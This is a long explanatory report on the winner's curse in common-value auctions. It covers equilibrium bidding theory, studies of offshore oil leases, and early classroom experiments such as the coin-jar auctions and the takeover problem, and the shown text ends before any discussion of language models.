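# The winner's curse in common-value auctions: human experiments and language models

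## Why the highest bidder tends to have overestimated

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much. Each bidder estimates the value, and the highest estimates tend to lead to the highest bids, so the winner is usually someone who guessed too high. The winner's curse is the loss, or the shortfall from expected profit, of winners who did not allow for this when they bid. Three petroleum engineers published the idea in 1971 to explain poor returns on offshore oil leases, and economists have disagreed ever since about how often real bidders make the mistake. To show that someone has overbid, one has to know what a bidder who reasoned correctly would have bid, which can be worked out from auction theory.

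### Values and auction formats

In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the item is worth to them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The quest for the perfect auction* (2020), a popular account of the work that won Robert Wilson and Paul Milgrom that year's economics prize, gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity. Other people's enthusiasm does not change what the dinner is worth to a given bidder. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much when bidding. The Academy's example is a raw diamond that several dealers want to cut and resell. Its resale value is the same whoever buys it, but each dealer has examined it separately and formed a different estimate. Economists call such a private, imperfect estimate a signal.

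Klemperer (2004), in *A Survey of Auction Theory*, distinguishes common from private values by whether a bidder would revise their valuation on learning what another bidder knows. The diamond dealer would, but the charity diner would not. Most real sales involve both kinds of value. A house buyer cares about the floor plan (private) and the resale price (common). The winner's curse comes from the common part, so theorists and experimenters mostly study it in auctions with purely common values.

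This report refers to three auction formats. In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. A second-price auction works the same way, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending, or English, auction, the price rises until one bidder remains. Theorists usually analyse a version in which the price rises continuously, everyone can see who has quit, and bidders who quit cannot return.

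With private values, a bidder in a second-price auction should simply bid what the item is worth to them. Suppose it is worth 100. Bidding 90 instead changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between 90 and 100, and then the bidder misses a profitable purchase. Bidding 110 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between 100 and 110, and then the bidder wins at a loss. Neither change can help, whatever the rivals do. The same reasoning applies to an English auction, where the bidder should stay in until the price reaches 100. A first-price auction is harder, because a bid of 100 guarantees a profit of zero. To make a profit, the bidder has to bid less, which lowers both the chance of winning and the price paid. Bidding below one's estimate of the value is called bid shading.

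Bidders in a common-value auction can't follow the advice to bid what the item is worth, because none of them knows its value. The winner's curse comes from bidders making the natural mistake of treating their own signals as that value.

### Unbiased estimates and their maximum

The mistake is easy to make because each person's estimate can be right on average. If an item is worth 100, four people might estimate it independently, with errors equally likely to fall anywhere from 12 too low to 12 too high. Their estimates divide the interval from 88 to 112 into five gaps that average 4.8 each. From lowest to highest, the estimates therefore average 92.8, 97.6, 102.4 and 107.2. Together they average 100, but the highest is, on average, 7.2 too high.

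With seven people, the gaps shrink to 3 and the highest estimate averages 109. As more people estimate, the average error in the highest estimate approaches the largest possible error. If each person bids their estimate in a first-price auction, the winner loses 7.2 on average against three rivals and 9 against six. Economists describe this as adverse selection because a bid tends to win when the item is worth less than the bidder thought.

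### The standard model

This example contains most of the model used in the laboratory work. Klemperer credits Wilson with introducing the pure common-value model in 1969 and with the first explicit equilibrium analysis of the winner's curse. The version with evenly spread errors became standard after Kagel and Levin used it in experiments in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (1986).

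A computer draws the common value, x0, uniformly from a wide range from L to H. It then draws a separate signal for each of N bidders, uniformly between x0 − e and x0 + e. The bidders know L, H, e and N, but each sees only their own signal, x.

Suppose a bidder's signal x lies well inside the range. Based on the signal alone, the value x0 is equally likely to be anywhere from x − e to x + e, so the naive estimate is x.

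Now suppose that x is the highest of the N signals. Some values of x0 have become much less plausible. If x0 were close to x + e, then x would be almost the lowest signal anyone could get, and all the rivals would have had to draw even lower ones. If x0 were close to x − e, then x would be almost the highest possible signal, and rivals below it are just what one would expect. To put numbers on this, write t = x − x0 + e for the distance from the bottom of the signal range up to x. One rival's signal falls below x with probability t/2e, and all N − 1 of them do so with probability (t/2e) to the power N − 1. Weighting every possible t between 0 and 2e by that probability gives an average t of 2eN/(N+1). Since x0 = x + e − t, the expected value of the item is

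x − e(N−1)/(N+1).

Estimating the value in this way, as if one's bid were already known to be the highest, is called conditioning on winning. With e = 12, the correction is 7.2 for four bidders and 9.0 for seven, which matches how much too high the top estimate was in the example. Kagel and Levin (2001) point out in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* that this correction is large. The item is worth at least x − e, so no sensible bidder would subtract more than e, and the correction for winning is already 60% of e with four bidders and 75% with seven.

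### What a rational bidder bids

Nearly all of this research compares bids with the equilibrium bid, which is the best bid for a risk-neutral bidder (one who cares only about average profit) when all the others are also bidding optimally.

In a second-price auction a bid settles whether the bidder wins and has no effect on the price. Raising it slightly therefore matters only in a near tie with the strongest rival. Crawford and Iriberri (2005), in *Level-k Auctions*, describe the rule as bidding the expected value conditional on just winning. When everyone follows the same rule, a tie in bids means a tie in signals, so the bidder should suppose that one rival also holds x and that the other N − 2 hold less. The calculation goes as before with one rival fewer in the weighting, and the equilibrium bid is

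x − e(N−2)/N.

For e = 12, that is x − 6.0 with four bidders and about x − 8.6 with seven. With two bidders it is x, because two equal signals give no reason to think either is too high.

In a first-price auction the winner also has to leave room for a profit. Write b(x) for the equilibrium bid at signal x, and suppose a bidder bids as though their signal were higher by some tiny amount d. The bid rises by d times the slope of b, and the bidder pays that extra whenever they would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/N. In return they win some near ties they would have lost. Those occur with probability d/2e, and each one brings the value in a tie less the bid. In equilibrium the cost and the gain balance:

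slope of b = (N/2e) × [x − e(N−2)/N − b(x)].

Try a bid that is always the signal minus a fixed amount. Its slope is 1, and the equation holds only if the fixed amount is e. The full solution has one more term:

b(x) = x − e + Y, where Y = [2e/(N+1)] × exp[−(N/2e)(x − L − e)].

The bid function includes Y because the item cannot be worth less than L. For a bidder with a signal x below L + e, this minimum is higher than x − e, so equilibrium bids there are above x − e. Y joins those bids smoothly to the bids at higher signals, then shrinks toward zero as the signal rises. With e = 12 and four bidders, Y is 4.8 at a signal of L + e, about 0.65 at 12 units higher, and less than 0.1 at 24 units higher, so experimenters mostly ignore it.

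Crawford and Iriberri give the constant as 2e/N, while Kagel and Levin give it as 2e/(N+1). Solving the same balance condition for signals below L + e gives a bid of L + (x − L + e)/(N+1), which meets the formula for higher signals only if the constant is 2e/(N+1). The term is negligible over most of the range anyway, as both pairs of economists note.

All these formulas hold for signals between L + e and H − e. Outside that interval, the end of the range gives the bidder extra information. Cox, Dinkin and Smith (1999), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, note that the bottom, middle and top of the range each need their own formula for the value given the highest signal.

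An English auction gives bidders some of this information before they have to commit. In equilibrium, the bidder with the lowest signal quits when the price reaches that signal, revealing it to the others. Kagel and Levin show that, if errors are evenly spread, each remaining bidder should then stay in until the price reaches the midpoint between the lowest signal and their own. That midpoint is the best estimate of the value for a bidder who supposes that their own signal is the highest. Bidders who know more can safely bid closer to the true value, so the seller earns more and the winner's average profit is half what it would be in a first-price auction.

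The table gives the numbers for e = 12, with signals far enough from the ends that Y is negligible.

| | Four bidders | Seven bidders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive estimate | x | x |
| Value if x is the highest signal | x − 7.2 | x − 9.0 |
| Second-price equilibrium bid | x − 6.0 | x − 8.6 |
| First-price equilibrium bid | x − 12 | x − 12 |
| Winner's average profit in equilibrium, first-price | 4.8 | 3.0 |
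| Winner's average profit in equilibrium, second-price | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Winner's average profit in equilibrium, English | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| Winner's average result if all bid x, first-price | −7.2 | −9.0 |
| Winner's average result if all bid x, second-price | −2.4 | −6.0 |

In the second-price auction, the holder of the top signal bids x − 6.0, which is more than the item's average value of x − 7.2. The winner still makes an average profit of 3.6 because the price is the runner-up's lower bid.

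### More rivals

In a first-price auction with private values, more rivals mean higher bids. When there are N bidders and their values are spread evenly from zero upwards, the equilibrium bid is (N−1)/N times the bidder's value. Someone who values the item at 100 bids 75 against three rivals and about 86 against six. Bidders learn nothing new about what the item is worth to them by winning, and a bidder who bids too far below their value will probably lose.

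With common values, that competitive pressure remains, but each extra rival also increases the amount by which the winner is likely to have overestimated. Thaler (1988) notes in *The Winner's Curse* that these two effects work in opposite directions and that finding the best bid is "not trivial". In the standard model, they cancel. With four bidders, the total shading of 12 consists of 7.2 to correct for overestimation and 4.8 for profit; with seven, the amounts are 9.0 and 3.0. The first-price bid therefore stays at x − 12 for any number of rivals, apart from the term Y, which shrinks as N grows and so lowers bids very slightly.

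A bidder may fully understand competition but treat the signal as a private value. Replacing the value in a tie with x in the balance condition gives this bidder's bid as x − 2e/N, which is x − 6.0 with four bidders and about x − 3.4 with seven. The bidder shades less as the field grows, even though the correction for winning gets larger. If everyone bids this way, the winner loses 1.2 on average with four bidders and nearly 5.6 with seven. Bids that rise with the number of rivals are therefore a useful sign of this mistake in data.

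The symptom is even easier to identify in second-price auctions. The winner does not pay their own bid, so competition gives bidders no reason to shade their bids less, and equilibrium bids must fall as rivals are added. Kagel, Levin and Harstad (1995) tested this prediction in *Comparative Static Effects of Number of Bidders and Public Information on Behavior*.

### Two meanings of the term

People use "winner's curse" to mean either an actual loss or a profit smaller than the bidder should have made. *The Winner's Curse* (Lind and Plott, 1991) uses the first meaning, defining the curse as winners systematically bidding above the item's value and losing money. Thaler allows for both, and calls the winner cursed even after a profitable purchase if the profit is less than they expected when they bid. In experiments, the researcher can compute the equilibrium, so the equilibrium profit is the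 natural benchmark for deciding whether a winner's profit is too small.

Suppose everyone in a first-price auction with e = 12 bids x − 8. With four bidders, the winner earns 0.8 on average, compared with 4.8 under equilibrium bidding. With seven bidders, the winner loses 1.0 on average. A study that counts only losses would find a curse in the larger group but not the smaller, although bidders in both made the same error. Much of the later dispute over how common the curse is arose because some researchers counted only losses, while others counted any profit below the equilibrium level.

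Many theorists use "winner's curse" in a third sense, which Kagel and Levin regret, to mean the correction itself. This is the gap between x and the expected value given that x is the highest signal, so even a bidder who corrects for it perfectly faces a winner's curse in this sense.

In equilibrium, fully rational bidders suffer neither the loss nor the shortfall on average. Their winning signals are still too high, by 7.2 or 9.0 in the example, but their bids allow for this. In a first-price auction, with Y negligible, they never lose money, because they bid e below their signals and no signal exceeds x0 + e. In a second-price auction, a rational winner can lose money through bad luck. With four bidders and e = 12, a runner-up whose signal is nearly 12 too high pushes the price almost 6 above the item's value. Gains in other auctions outweigh such losses.

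The equilibrium bid assumes that rivals are rational, but in the standard first-price auction this assumption matters very little. Crawford and Iriberri find that x − e is still very close to the best bid when rivals simply bid their own signals or all subtract any fixed amount between 0 and e. In a second-price auction, naive rivals lower the best bid. With e = 12 and three rivals who bid their own signals, a bidder should bid x − 8, two units less than in equilibrium.

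The break-even line x − e(N−1)/(N+1) requires weaker assumptions than the equilibrium does. As long as the bidder with the highest signal usually wins, anyone who regularly bids above that line in a first-price auction will lose money on average, whatever they believe about the other bidders. Cox and colleagues dispute much else in Kagel and Levin's analysis, but they accept comparing winning bids with this line as a correct measure of the curse when all signals are private.

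## Oil leases: the 1971 claim and later tests on lease records

In the early 1960s the Atlantic Refining Company won almost every tract it bid on at a sale of drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, which strained its budget for a couple of years. Ed Capen, then a geophysicist in its research department, later described the aftermath to the AAPG Explorer, a petroleum geologists' magazine. Managers asked the researchers how to avoid a repeat. At the next sale, several departments lowered the bids without telling each other, and the company bought nothing. Geologists had cut the estimated chance of finding oil, geophysicists had cut the expected size of the deposits, and the researcher Bill Campbell had taken off another 30% or so.

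Campbell and Robert Clapp then wrote a computer model that simulated the bidding 20,000 times, and Capen took over Campbell's part of the work in 1965. Their employer, which became Atlantic Richfield after a merger in 1966, used the model to set its offshore bids from 1967. In 1971 the three men published their reasoning in the paper *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*, which introduced the term "winner's curse".

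### The 1971 argument

The US government sells offshore leases in first-price auctions. In the sales that economists have studied most, the highest bidder on a tract paid its bid immediately, had five years to explore, and owed the government one-sixth of the revenue from any oil or gas. Companies could carry out seismic surveys before the sale but could not drill on the tract. Oil sells for about the same price whoever extracts it, so a lease is worth roughly the same to every company, but even with surveys, companies can still disagree widely about how much oil there is.

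Several companies had reviewed their results in the Gulf, and Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that since 1950 the region had paid off at "something less than the local credit union" (quoted in Thaler). They also showed that among serious competitors, the highest bid on a tract was commonly 5 to 10 times the lowest, and could be 100 times. At the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77% of the tracts, and at least four times as much on 26%.

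From these observations, the engineers inferred that the winners were usually the companies that had overestimated most, and that returns were low because the winners had not allowed for this. A version of their own model shows that the spread of bids cannot confirm that inference. The engineers assumed that estimates follow a lognormal distribution, in which an estimate of twice the typical value is as likely as one of half that value. They had seen this pattern in actual bids, and it is expected when an estimate is the product of several uncertain quantities, such as the area and thickness of a deposit.

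Suppose that about two-thirds of estimates lie between half and twice the true value, and that four companies bid. Taking geometric averages, the highest estimate is then 2.04 times the true value and the second-highest is 1.23 times. The winner pays about twice what the tract is worth if every company bids its full estimate, and about 61% of what it is worth if every company bids 30% of its estimate. In both cases, the winning bid is 1.66 times the runner-up's. A wide gap between the top two bids shows that the companies' estimates differed, which makes the winner's curse possible, but it doesn't show whether the companies lowered their bids to allow for it.

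Capen suggests bidding roughly 30% of the estimated value, depending on competition and uncertainty. With seven companies in the example, the highest estimate rises to 2.55 times the true value, so each company should allow for a larger error. The 1971 paper illustrates this by saying that a company should feel "ill" after winning against 50 others.

As evidence for the model, Capen says it predicted reasonably well how many leases the company would win and how much it would spend. This is a good test of whether the model described rivals' bids correctly, but not of whether those rivals overpaid. Atlantic Richfield also had an interest in persuading its rivals that they had overpaid, and the head of research called publication "legalized collusion". A company that corrects for the winner's curse while its rivals do not will win few leases, so it gains if they lower their bids too.

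*On Competitive Bidding* (1975) used a mathematical model of bidding to show that winners tend to have overestimated, as the engineers had claimed, and that this holds under much more general conditions than those of an oil lease sale. This settled the statistical part of the 1971 argument. Economists still needed to know what the leases had produced to find out whether companies had failed to allow for the effect.

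### What the leases earned

Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen followed 1,223 leases that the government issued in the Gulf between 1954 and 1969 (*The Rate of Return Earned by Lessees under Cash Bonus Bidding*, 1983). Thaler reports that 62% of the leases were dry and another 16% produced something but lost money. With future income discounted at 12.5% a year, companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease. Thaler argues that the companies must have expected to do better when they bid, so they suffered at least the milder form of the winner's curse.

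The high failure rate is weak evidence by itself. Thaler acknowledges the same problem in publishing, where most books that publishers buy at auction fail to earn back the author's advance. A few bestsellers could cover the losses on the other books, just as a few large oil fields could cover the losses on the other leases. The average return is more informative, but Mead and colleagues interpreted it differently from Thaler. In *Competition in Outer Shelf Oil and Gas Lease Auctions* (1986), they concluded that the leases had earned competitive returns, close to what companies could have expected from other investments.

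They also differ on whether companies were lucky. Thaler points out that crude oil rose from $3 to $35 a barrel between 1970 and 1981. No bidder could have foreseen this rise, and without it returns would have been even lower. According to Mead and colleagues, most companies probably received about the price they had expected, because federal price controls applied to oil from these older leases.

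Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, studied 1,200 leases from the same years and found an average profit of $1.63 million per lease in 1972 dollars. They discounted income at 5% a year after inflation, assumed that companies expected constant prices, and left out taxes and the cost of pre-sale surveys. Whether the average lease made or lost money depends on such assumptions, so average returns can't show how well companies bid.

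The three economists therefore calculated the profit each bidder would have made if it had won every tract it bid on, at the price it bid. Shell would have earned $5.09 million per tract, but it earned only $3.25 million per tract on those it won. Standard Oil of California would have earned $5.76 million but earned $1.57 million. Most of the others also earned less on the tracts they won, as one would expect if companies tend to win tracts whose value they have overestimated.

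Next, they recalculated each bidder's profit as if it had multiplied all its bids by some constant while its rivals' bids stayed the same. If everyone was already bidding optimally, the most profitable multiplier should be close to 1. For 12 of the 18 bidders, some of which were consortia or groups of small firms, it was below 1. Shell's was 0.85, which would have added only $24 million to its profit of $533 million. Standard Oil of California's was 0.30, which would have raised its profit from $196 million to $358 million.

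Texaco lost $374 million on 44 leases, and its best multiplier was 0.15. Thaler describes the company as "particularly cursed", but it would have lost $1.18 million per tract even if it had won every tract it bid on. This means its estimates were too high in general, whereas the winner's curse can hurt even bidders whose estimates are right on average. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau thought that some of the other companies had probably overvalued tracts or made too little allowance for the winner's curse. However, the multipliers were calculated with hindsight, and a few depend on the results from one or two tracts.

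### The number of rivals

If companies ignore the winner's curse, they should do worst on tracts with many bidders, because the correction for winning grows with the number of rivals. The leases seemed to fit this prediction. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that profits in unexplored areas generally fell as the number of bidders rose. When seven or more companies bid, the winner lost money on average, even though these tracts were quite valuable. Inexperience can't explain the losses, since tracts with many bidders did worse relative to those with few in the later sales.

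Companies that bid correctly could produce the same pattern if they did not know how many rivals they had. They would have to correct their bids for a typical number of rivals, so they would correct too much on tracts with few bidders and too little on tracts with many. They would earn more than they expected where there were few bidders and less where there were many, even if their bids were right on average. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau considered this explanation as plausible as the winner's curse.

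Gilley, Karels and Leone (1986), in *Uncertainty, Experience and the "Winner's Curse" in OCS Lease Bidding*, examined bids instead of profits. Earlier studies had used only submitted bids, which biases the results because companies with discouraging estimates tend not to bid. To correct for this, the three economists also modelled each company's decision whether to bid. Where the value of tracts was very uncertain, companies bid less when they had more rivals. In a sale where companies had earlier experience and already owned closely related tracts, they did not bid less when they had more rivals.

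We would expect this if bidders allowed for the winner's curse, since better estimates need a smaller correction. However, bids can fall as rivals are added even in a private-value auction, if the bidders' values are correlated. *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter, 2003) cites Pinkse and Tan's proof of this and concludes that a stronger test has to compare bids with what the tracts turned out to be worth.

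### Tracts next to known deposits

Most of these leases were for wildcat tracts, in areas where nobody had drilled. The government also sold drainage tracts, which lie next to a tract where a company has already found oil or gas. From its drilling, that company knows much more than outsiders, who rely on surveys and whatever production they can observe. Hendricks and Porter (1988), in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, compared the two kinds of tract. The table gives their figures for 1954 to 1969, with money in millions of 1972 dollars.

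| | Wildcat tracts | Drainage tracts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number sold | 1,056 | 144 |
| Share drilled | 71% | 86% |
| Share productive | 36% | 60% |
| Average number of bidders | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| Average winning bid | 2.67 | 5.76 |
| Average value after drilling costs | 5.27 | 13.51 |
| Average profit | 1.22 | 4.63 |

Drainage tracts were safer and far more profitable, yet fewer companies bid on them. Outsiders had good reason to be careful, because they were most likely to win when the neighbour knew that the tract was poor. But they should still bid sometimes, because otherwise the neighbour could win every good tract at the minimum price, and an outsider could profit by bidding slightly more.

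Suppose a tract is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, the neighbour knows its value exactly, and there is no minimum price. In equilibrium, the neighbour bids half the value. An outsider who bids 30 wins only if the tract is worth less than 60. Such tracts are worth 30 on average, so the outsider breaks even, as with any other bid up to 50.

Outsiders also need to be unpredictable. If one of them always bid 40, the neighbour would bid just over 40 whenever the tract was worth more than that, and the outsider would win only tracts worth 20 on average. In equilibrium, the highest outside bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 50, and the neighbour's best response is to bid half the tract's value.

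The results were close to this prediction. Neighbours kept about 44% of the value of the drainage tracts, while outsiders made roughly zero profit. Outsiders lost money on tracts where no neighbour bid, and made up for it on tracts where they outbid a neighbour. They would probably have lost money overall if they had ignored what winning implied about a tract's value. This is some of the best evidence that companies allowed for the winner's curse in their bids.

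The neighbours' profits may have a cause besides better information. For 74 tracts, more than one company owned a neighbouring lease, but more than one neighbour bid on only 17 of them. Hendricks and Porter suspect that neighbours coordinated their bids, which they could legally do by forming a consortium.

### Did companies allow for winning on wildcat tracts?

In their 2003 study, Hendricks and colleagues returned to wildcat tracts, using records for 1,260 tracts off Texas and Louisiana that received bids between 1954 and 1970, with production up to 1991. They also used a better measure of competition, counting how many of the twelve largest companies and consortia had bid on each tract or on others nearby. This count was closer to what bidders knew, because companies employed scouts who could see which rivals were surveying an area, but not which tracts those rivals would bid on.

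On tracts with up to six of these potential bidders, the winning bid averaged $2.76 million in 1982 dollars, and the tracts yielded an average of $8.00 million after drilling costs and royalties. With seven or more, the averages were $8.51 million and $12.12 million. Winners therefore gained an average of about $5.2 million and $3.6 million per tract, a difference that was not statistically significant. The losses on crowded tracts disappeared when the economists sorted tracts by the number of potential bidders instead of actual bids. This supports the idea that companies had misjudged how many rivals would bid, rather than simply ignored the winner's curse.

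The economists then estimated how large an allowance companies needed to make. They compared all the tracts on which companies had bid a given amount with those they had won at that amount. The tracts they won were worth less, by an average of $2.73 million when there were few potential bidders and $6.13 million when there were many. Even so, winning bids at every level were below the average value of the tracts won, though Texaco was again an exception.

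A bidder can make a profit and still bid too much, so Hendricks and colleagues also tested whether bids were optimal. They used the condition that, in equilibrium, the cost of bidding slightly more equals the gain from winning a few near ties. If G is the probability that all rival bids are below b, and g is the probability density of the highest rival bid at b, then a company that bids b must think that a tract on which it ties is worth

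b + G/g.

In the standard model with four bidders and e = 12, for example, b is x − 12 and G/g is 6. Adding them gives x − 6, the expected value in a tie. For oil leases, the economists could estimate G and g from the bids, then compare the result with what tracts had yielded when the top two bids were nearly equal.

On tracts with seven or more potential bidders, what the tracts yielded agreed with what the bids implied for most bids, though not for some below $500,000 or above $10 million. With six or fewer, tracts that drew bids above about $1 million yielded less than the bids implied, so companies had bid too much. Hendricks and colleagues attribute this to companies overestimating what the tracts were worth. Neglect of the winner's curse is a less likely cause, since it should have led to more overbidding on the tracts with more potential bidders. They also tested a model in which companies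 understand their chance of winning but ignore what winning implies about the tract's value, and rejected it for both groups of tracts.

These tests still depend on a rough measure of what each tract was worth. The economists had to assume a discount rate, use survey averages for drilling costs, and assume that companies expected prices to stay the same. They counted undrilled tracts as worth zero. More importantly, nobody outside the companies knows what estimates they had when they bid, so an economist can check whether bids were reasonable on average but can't calculate the right bid for a particular company on a particular tract. Companies may also have known things about a tract that affected everyone's bids but aren't in the records. Hendricks and colleagues warn that this could make optimal bids fail their test.

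Some economists doubt that the leases had a common value. Li, Perrigne and Vuong (2000) treated them as private-value auctions, in which companies bid differently because their costs differ. Hendricks and colleagues calculated that, if this were true, winners would have expected to gain about $20 million per tract. That seems far too much, because surveying a tract and preparing a bid cost each company only hundreds of thousands of dollars, and such profits should have attracted more bidders. Differences in drilling costs also seem too small to explain the differences in bids. An exploratory well cost about $1 million, while the highest bid averaged over $6 million and the second-highest about $3 million. Hendricks and colleagues conclude that leases have both common and private value, but that the common part matters more.

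### Later sales and other markets

Some people still treat the gap between the top two bids as a measure of overbidding. Walls's *Winner's curse* covers deep-water sales in the Gulf from 2000 to 2018. Since 2010, winning bids on tracts with at least two bidders averaged slightly more than double the next bid. In 2012 the Norwegian company Statoil outbid its nearest rival, or the minimum price, by $126 million on a single block. Walls regards such gaps as a sign that the winner's curse is still common, but, as with the 1971 figures, they could instead mean that companies' estimates differ widely.

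One method that Walls describes for choosing a bid contains the error. It multiplies the chance of winning by the difference between the estimated value and the bid, then picks the bid that gives the largest product. In Walls's example, a company that believes a block is worth $30 million would bid $4.2 million. The bid is low, but the method never reduces the $30 million to allow for the likelihood that a winning bidder's estimate is too high.

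According to *Not Knowing the Competition*, 93% of the offshore tracts sold between 1998 and 2002 attracted only one or two bids. A winner with so little competition can still overpay. If other companies surveyed the tract and decided not to bid, their decision suggests that it is worth less.

Baseball's free agents, players who can sign with any team, are one of the best-known examples of the winner's curse outside the oil industry. Cassing and Douglas (1980), whom Thaler cites, concluded that teams overpaid for them. The main difficulty with this conclusion is that a player may be worth more to some teams than to others. A team in a large city can sell more tickets with the same pitcher, so it may have good reason to pay a price that looks too high to others.

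In company takeovers, the target's shareholders usually gain a lot, while the buyer gains little or nothing. Roll (1986) proposed that buyers overestimate their ability to spot undervalued companies, and bid only when their estimate is above the market price. In Thaler's account, this makes takeovers a case of the winner's curse. *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, also from the AAPG Explorer, cites supporting evidence from the economist John Morgan, who notes that a company's share price tends to fall when it wins a bidding war.

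Competition could also explain why buyers gain so little. If a merger creates value and several companies want the target, they will bid up the price until most of the gain goes to the target's shareholders, even if no bidder makes a mistake. This explanation is weaker when the buyer's share price falls, although investors may also be reacting to what they learn about the buyer's managers from the purchase.

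## The first experiments: jars of coins and the takeover problem, 1983 to 1991

Experimenters, unlike economists studying oil leases, can sell an item whose value they know and ask the bidders to estimate it. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) did both in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, using jars of coins and paper clips. Kagel and Levin call this the first experiment to demonstrate the winner's curse.

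### Jars worth eight dollars

The bidders were 419 MBA students in 12 microeconomics classes at Boston University. Each class took part in four first-price auctions, for 800 pennies, 160 nickels, 200 large paper clips and 400 small paper clips. The researchers assigned a cash value of four cents to each large clip and two cents to each small one. Each lot was worth $8, but the students did not know this.

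The winner paid their bid and received the lot's value in cash. A winning bid of $7 on a lot worth $8 earned $1, and liking the object gave nobody a reason to bid more. According to Kagel and Levin, winners who lost money paid out of their own pockets or from their earnings in other auctions. The students also wrote down their best estimate of each lot's value and a range that they were 90% sure contained it. The closest estimate in each auction earned a $2 prize. Nobody learned any results until all four auctions were over.

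On average, the students estimated the value at $5.13, which was $2.87 too low. The average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost an average of $2.01.

These losses came from the highest bids in a wide spread. The students on average underestimated the jars' value, so a general tendency to overestimate it can't explain the losses. The typical student did not bid aggressively either. Bazerman and Samuelson fitted two equations to the bids, one implying an average bid of about $2 and the other nearly $4, both below the average estimate.

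Low estimates should have protected the winners somewhat, as should any dislike of risk. Bazerman and Samuelson calculate that if the lots had been worth only $5.13, the average estimate, winners making the same bids would have lost $4.88 on average.

### Group size and uncertainty

Each student received a sheet giving the number of bidders in their auction, which ranged from 4 to 26. The sheet stressed that they were competing only against those bidders, not the whole class. Everyone in a class had the same group size in a given auction, but the size changed between auctions.

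The researchers worked out who would have won in every possible group of the stated size and averaged the winning bids, without dividing the classes into groups. In a class of 40 with groups of 10, for example, the highest bidder in the class belongs to a quarter of the possible groups and wins all of them. The second-highest bidder wins the groups that include them but not the highest bidder, and so on.

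Group size had no significant effect on individual bids, which changed by about one cent with each extra bidder. But the average winning bid rose by about 18 cents with each extra bidder, or roughly $4 between the smallest groups and the largest. The highest bid tends to be higher in a larger group, even if nobody bids differently.

Bazerman and Samuelson regard the unchanged bids as a mistake and suggest that all bidders should lower their bids by 18 cents for each extra rival, which would keep the average winning bid constant. However, in the standard model of a first-price auction, rational bids hardly depend on the number of rivals. The students' estimates did not follow that model, so it can't be used to work out how they should have responded, but it shows that unchanged bids are not necessarily a mistake. The losses are better evidence that the students bid too much.

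Bazerman and Samuelson measured uncertainty by the average width of the students' 90% ranges, which went from $5.20 for the small paper clips to $6.58 for the large ones. Other things being equal, a student whose range was a dollar wider bid only three cents less. But the average winning bid rose by $3.61 for each extra dollar of average uncertainty. The researchers concluded that uncertainty affected winning bids more than group size did. For the large clips, their equation predicts a loss with as few as four bidders.

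The effect of uncertainty is harder to establish than that of group size, because the researchers set the group sizes but only measured the uncertainty. They used four kinds of lot, and students gave higher estimates for the lots they were less sure about (the correlation was 0.74). The average estimate correlated more closely with the winning bid (0.45) than uncertainty did (0.36), but the equation for winning bids doesn't include the average estimate. Some of the apparent effect of uncertainty may therefore come from students bidding more for lots they thought were worth more.

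### Inflated bids and missing controls

The average loss of $2.01 overstates the typical loss in the 48 auctions. The winning bid was below $8 in 22 of them, so those winners made a profit. It was between $8 and $9 in three auctions and above $9 in the other 23. The median winning bid was therefore between $8 and $9, a loss of less than a dollar.

Bazerman and Samuelson acknowledge that a handful of "grossly inflated bids" strongly affected the results. For example, if one student in a class of 40 bids $40 and the class is divided into groups of 20, that student wins in half of the possible groups. If the winning bid in the other half averages $7, the overall average is $23.50.

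An inflated bid is a clear case of the winner's curse if the student badly overestimated the number of pennies and bid accordingly, but not if the student misunderstood the rules or did not take the auction seriously. Bids generally rose with estimates, by about 53 cents for each extra dollar of estimated value, so winners would tend to be people with high estimates. But the average winning bid depends so much on a few students that it is a poor guide to how many of the others failed to allow for the fact that a winner's estimate is probably too high.

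The experiment also provides no equilibrium bid to compare with the students' bids, because the students estimated the jars' values by eye instead of receiving signals from a known distribution. They could not know that their estimates were too low on average. A bidder who did know this should have raised their estimate before adjusting for the winner's curse. Without an equilibrium bid, the experiment can show that winners lost money, but not how far winners' profits fell below the equilibrium level in the auctions where they gained.

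Kagel and Levin also object that the students had no experience of such auctions and got no feedback from one auction to the next, so the losses may have been beginners' mistakes. In a longer experiment, the students who bid most wildly might have learned from their losses or run out of money.

### The takeover problem

Samuelson and Bazerman's next task involved no rivals and no estimates. They introduced it in a working paper published the following year, *The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations* (1984). The participant represents a company that wants to buy another company, the target, which is running a large oil exploration project. Under its present management, the target's shares will be worth nothing if the project fails completely and $100 each if it succeeds completely. All values from $0 to $100 are equally likely.

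The target will be worth 50% more to the buyer than under its present management, whatever the project's outcome. The buyer must make a single offer before anyone knows that outcome. The target's managers will know it when they reply, and will accept any offer at or above the company's value under their own management.

Write V for that value and b for the offer. If b is no more than 100, the seller accepts only when V is at most b, which happens with probability b/100. When the seller accepts, V is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to b, so it averages b/2. The company is then worth an average of 1.5 × b/2, or 0.75b, to the buyer, who has paid b. The buyer's expected payoff is

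(b/100) × (0.75b − b) = −b²/400.

Every positive offer loses money on average, so the best offer is zero. Offering more than 100 loses even more, because the seller accepts any offer of 100 or more and the company is worth only 75 to the buyer on average.

| Offer | Chance that the seller accepts | Average value to the buyer if the seller accepts | Average result if the seller accepts | Expected payoff |
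| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 30% | 22.5 | −7.5 | −2.25 |
| 50 | 50% | 37.5 | −12.5 | −6.25 |
| 60 | 60% | 45 | −15 | −9 |
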